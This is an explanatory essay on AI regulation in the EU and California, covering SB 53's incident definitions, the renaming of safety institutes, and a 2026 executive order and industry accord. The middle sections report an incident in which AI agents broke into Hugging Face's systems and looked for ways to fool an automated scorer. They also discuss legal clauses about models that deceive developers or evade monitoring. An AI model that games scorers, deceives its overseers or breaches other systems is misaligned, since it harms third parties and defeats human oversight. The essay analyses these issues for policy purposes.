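The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that added the ban, gives examples of suitable safeguards. Developers could change the model by cleaning its training data or training it to refuse. They could also filter its outputs, restrict its use or look for signs of abuse. The law doesn't forbid developing the technical ability to generate images.

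Legislators named a harmful output but not its source, which left engineers to choose how to prevent it. The right measure depends on how a company offers its model. A company that runs its own image website can filter every picture before a user sees it. If it lets anyone download the model, users can remove the filter, so the company may have to rely on the model's training instead.

### What applies in December 2026

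The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the two parts of the AI Act are at different stages. The table's deadline for older models comes from the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| Date | What starts |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Ban on systems that generate the sexual material described above |
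| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for most models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI were due in August 2026, but legislators postponed them because, according to the omnibus law, technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up. Because of this delay, the rules the EU enforces today make it seem much more concerned with models than with their use. Some systems may never come under the high-risk rules. For example, a hiring tool that a company installs before December 2027 will be covered only if its design later changes significantly. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 whether or not their systems change.

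The European Commission can now demand information about general-purpose models and access to them, require measures to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Nemko Digital, a compliance company, reports that the Commission began enforcement by asking AI laboratories for information about their security, and that these requests were not findings of wrongdoing.

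The EU AI Office also needs staff to use these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organization Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The omnibus law also shows how rewording a definition can remove a duty. Some AI systems count as high-risk because they are a "safety component" of a product. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems used only for purposes such as convenience or performance no longer qualify, unless their failure would endanger people. The developer of a convenience feature may therefore have fewer mitigations to build, although the feature hasn't changed.

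In this case the wording clearly affects what companies must do, but legislators chose it to narrow a category they had already decided was too broad.

### California's definitions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, often called SB 53, became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in a database of AI legislation, defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The definition also specifies the model's part in the harm, which could be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

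Singhal argues that such laws treat the model as the only cause of its failures, but quotes the phrase about evading control and omits the opening of the same sentence, which describes the developer's conduct.

The phrase about evading control also has less effect on incident reports than it seems to. A model that escapes its developer's control doesn't meet the definition unless the escape could contribute to a disaster on that scale. A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which covers four things:

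- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

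The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI's duty to report it under this law would probably depend on whether the agents used deception. METR found that the agents were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. The test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exclusion might not apply. But a lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, and that fooling one doesn't make a catastrophe more likely. Most people would consider the breach of another company's computers to be the incident, but the breach doesn't determine whether OpenAI has to report it.

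The EU defines a "serious incident" by its harm, such as death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not the AI deceived anyone. A harmless deception could therefore be reportable in California but not in the EU, while a costly accident without deception could be reportable only in the EU. In this respect, the definitions change what developers have to look for and record.

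The California form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. Singhal proposes that incident reports also state who made the relevant decisions. California's form doesn't require this, so a developer could describe how a model got around its monitoring without mentioning that staff had ignored an alert. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from January 2027 the state must publish anonymized summaries every year.

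### What developers must build in California

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. In the framework, they must explain how they set capability thresholds, reduce risks, use outside assessors, protect model weights and manage their own use of models. The law doesn't require particular measures, so one developer could rely on retraining and another on isolation, and both could comply.

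The law also covers internal use more directly than the EU's does. Large developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

The bill's history is a rough test of whether definitions determine duties. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, and then asked a group of experts to propose a new approach, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. In his veto message, Newsom objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings, an argument close to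 Narayanan and Kapoor's. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only very large models but imposes much lighter duties. The weight of the duties and industry's opposition to them probably mattered more than how the bill described the risk.

An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an earlier version of SB 53 that required yearly outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. That version's definition of catastrophic risk opened much like the final one, with the developer's own conduct. Legislators removed the audit requirement before the bill became law, so they kept most of the definition but dropped an important remedy.

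### Regulating the company

Some proposals would base regulatory triggers on the company rather than the model. In 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach, which they called entity-based regulation. Such a law might apply to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, and might cover its security, testing procedures and staff's power to stop an experiment.

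The Hugging Face incident shows the appeal of rules that don't depend on training computation. On-call staff at OpenAI advised that the test didn't need to be stopped, and a threshold for training computation would not have changed that advice. A rule about who may halt a test, and when they must, would apply to any model. A developer can also make a model more capable after training by letting it work longer on each problem, and a training threshold doesn't count that extra computation.

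But a small company could train a dangerous model, and a large one could spend heavily on harmless products. Regulators would also still have to judge whether a company's safeguards were strong enough, which depends partly on what its models can do.

California's law combines the two approaches. It uses training computation to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine how much they must do, so two companies with equally capable models can have different duties. The EU has moved a little in the same direction. Orrick notes that the AI Office now has exclusive authority over most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, so one regulator can examine both the system and the model.

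Singhal wants developers that keep their methods secret to be liable for every reported harm unless they can show that their model was not the cause. A developer that registered its training practices with a public authority would instead be assessed against a recognized standard. This would give companies a financial reason to be open without requiring particular safeguards. However, proving that a model did not cause a harm could be extremely difficult.

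The table compares the rules now on the books, including the high-risk rules that don't apply yet.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, systemic risk | Capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Developer | Test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| EU, high-risk use | The use, such as hiring | Deployer, with separate duties for the supplier | Oversee, monitor, keep logs, stop if dangerous |
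| EU, sexual images | An intended or foreseeable output | Developer and deployer | Developer: use adequate safeguards. Deployer: don't use AI for this purpose |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Developer | Report incidents; if large, publish and follow a framework |

Every row includes at least one measure other than a change to the model. The trigger mostly determines who has to act, and legislators then have some freedom to choose the duties.

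### Two institutes drop "safety"

The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government linked the new name to threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work wouldn't change but also promised a "renewed focus".

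The institute's publications suggest that its work changed less than its name. Its evaluations from May 2024 had already tested whether models could help with cyberattacks and with dangerous chemistry and biology. After the renaming, it kept working on problems usually called "safety". In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control and acting as people intend, which would be a strange choice if the word "security" had determined its research. The criminal misuse team was new, but the government announced it together with the name, so its creation is not evidence that the name changed the institute's work.

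In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Policy and leadership had changed months earlier. In January, President Trump signed an order that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for an action plan within 180 days (Federal Register, 2025). The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February.

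In late 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. In September 2025 the renamed center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered their security and how often they repeated Chinese government narratives. The action plan published in July had required the center to examine Chinese models in this way, though the words "standards and innovation" in its name do not suggest such work.

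Both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names within four months of each other, yet one institute then funded alignment research and the other examined foreign rivals. The institutes' instructions explain this difference better than the name changes do. The names may still affect, for instance, who applies for jobs or which companies agree to cooperate. Researchers could test this by comparing job applications and testing agreements in the weeks before and after each renaming, while budgets and instructions stayed the same.

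### "Super Intelligence"

A more recent American renaming changed less beyond the wording. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order covers official communications, websites, reports and policy documents, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now.

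Trump's "superintelligence" rebrand is close to a pure change of name, so it is a useful test of whether words alone can matter. If agencies put tighter limits on their systems because the new name made the technology sound more powerful, that would be evidence that they can. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that some agencies still say "AI". Researchers could therefore compare the permissions that similar systems have at agencies that switched quickly and at those that didn't. The comparison would be imperfect, since agencies that switched quickly may also be closer to the White House in other ways.

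Giella reports that on December 4 President Trump explained the name by calling "super" more accurate than "artificial". He added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that people should take some care with it. Someone who took this seriously might want stronger controls, but Trump proposed none in the remark.

The order could have larger effects later. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. Giella notes that developers usually use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. If a future law adopted that meaning, its duties might not apply to an ordinary refund agent, but if it kept the old definition under the new name, it would cover the same systems as today.

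### The White House Accord

The president also signed an agreement with technology executives on the day of the order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, describes the agreement as separate from the renaming. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

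These duties apply to the company. The White House's earlier *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) were more closely tied to particular models. They began with red teaming, and where they mentioned particular models, they applied only to ones more powerful than the company's current best. A company could have met the red-teaming commitment by testing its next model, without changing its staff or procedures. A permanent safety team can also deal with older models and internal experiments.

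The name "Super Intelligence" emphasizes the machine's power. Klonick's argument about the Hugging Face incident suggests that such a name would come with a demand for an off switch, like the one in the AI Kill Switch Act. The administration instead paired it with staff and auditors, which are closer to what Klonick recommends. This single case is some evidence against a simple link between dramatic descriptions and blunt remedies.

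Any safety work that follows can't be credited to the name either. The agreement came two months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, when companies had good reasons to show that they were taking precautions. The agreement also gave them tasks and deadlines, which a new name alone does not. Researchers could try to separate the effect of the name from that of the agreement by studying federal agencies, which had to adopt the name but aren't among the companies that agreed to hire auditors.

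The agreement is voluntary, and its effect will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and whether anyone acts on their findings. The minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so some auditors may start work before they know what they should check.
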